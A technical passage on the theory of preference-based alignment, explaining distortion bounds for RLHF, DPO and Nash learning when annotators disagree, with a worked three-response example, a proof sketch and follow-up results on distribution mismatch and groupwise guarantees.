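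The coverage coefficient can also account for a change of prompts. If users send only prompts from a particular 1% of the training distribution, the coefficient is at least 10, so the average reward error could be ten times the root-mean-square error measured in training. If users send prompts that never occur in training, the coefficient is infinite. Bounds based on features can still hold for these prompts if the same linear reward applies to them and the labelled pairs cover the features that matter for them. The same is true of DPO when the policy and the reward share those features.

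### Annotators who disagree

Most of the bounds so far assume one reward behind all the labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead gives each user their own utility, between 0 and 1, for each response to a single prompt. Users choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in their utilities multiplied by a number $b$ (written $\beta$ in the paper). At $b=4.6$, a user picks a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time.

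A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves with unlimited labels, in the worst case over populations of users. Only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference count. If each user supplies one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 1.08 at $b=1$ and 2.34 at $b=4.6$.

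The reason is that pooled labels can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 18.7% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. At $b=4.6$, every response beats every other half the time, so the labels can't show that the first response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others only 0.081.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Consider three responses, with $b=6$.

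| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A has an average utility of 0.165 and B has 0.01. But against C, B wins 1.24% of comparisons and A wins 1.16%, because the few users who like B nearly always choose it. If almost every labelled pair includes C, the reward model scores B slightly above A. If the reference policy also almost never produces C and gives A and B half the probability each, the KL limit can rule out C while still letting the policy put nearly all its probability on B. Users would then get about one-sixteenth of the utility that A would give them. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $b$. If the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, it can be unlimited at any $b$.

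The KL penalty affects the size of this loss. In the example, B's reward is only about 0.07 higher than A's. With a penalty of strength 0.1, B becomes about twice as likely as A, and the best average utility available at the same KL divergence is 1.8 times the policy's.

DPO does no better than RLHF here. Gölz and colleagues show that the two are equivalent in their setting, since both fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to the same labels and the policy can represent any distribution. Nash learning from human feedback succeeds without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average, and its distortion exactly matches the lower limit.

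The proof is short. Write $U$ for average utility. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\tfrac14$, and its average slope between 0 and $b$ is $\ell=(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12)/b$. These two slopes bound the rate at which one policy beats another:

$$\Pr(\pi_1\text{ beats }\pi_2)-\tfrac12\ \le\ b\left(\tfrac14U(\pi_1)-\ell\,U(\pi_2)\right).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero. The ratio of the two utilities is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is the lower limit above.

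*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, traces RLHF's exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the reference policy produces. In the example, C dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Let $B$ bound the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. For RLHF with clipped rewards, in a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion is of order $bB$, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it is of order $b$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

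A moderate mismatch therefore causes little loss. If no response is more than 100 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, $B$ is at most about 4.6. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in its lay summary, describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But mismatches between language models can be large. If two models' log-probabilities differ by 0.5 per token on even one 200-token response, $B$ is at least 100. The result also assumes reward clipping, which has no natural equivalent in DPO, so it may not extend to DPO.

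With mixed preferences, more labels no longer bring the learned reward closer to users' average utility. The guarantees of Zhu, Zhao, Song, Kim and Huang and their colleagues all rely on a true Bradley-Terry reward, so they don't apply in their original form. RLHF and DPO still converge to the best single-reward fit, but that fit depends on which pairs annotators compared. The reward shift bound holds if we take average utility as the true reward, but its error term doesn't shrink to zero with more labels. The original guarantees still hold approximately when $b$ is small, because the logistic curve is then nearly straight and win rates reflect average differences in utility.

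Information about who gave each label can recover some of what pooling loses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that responds differently to different groups of users, even when the groups overlap. Their method matches Gölz and colleagues' best possible distortion for every group at once. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit lets the policy choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning.
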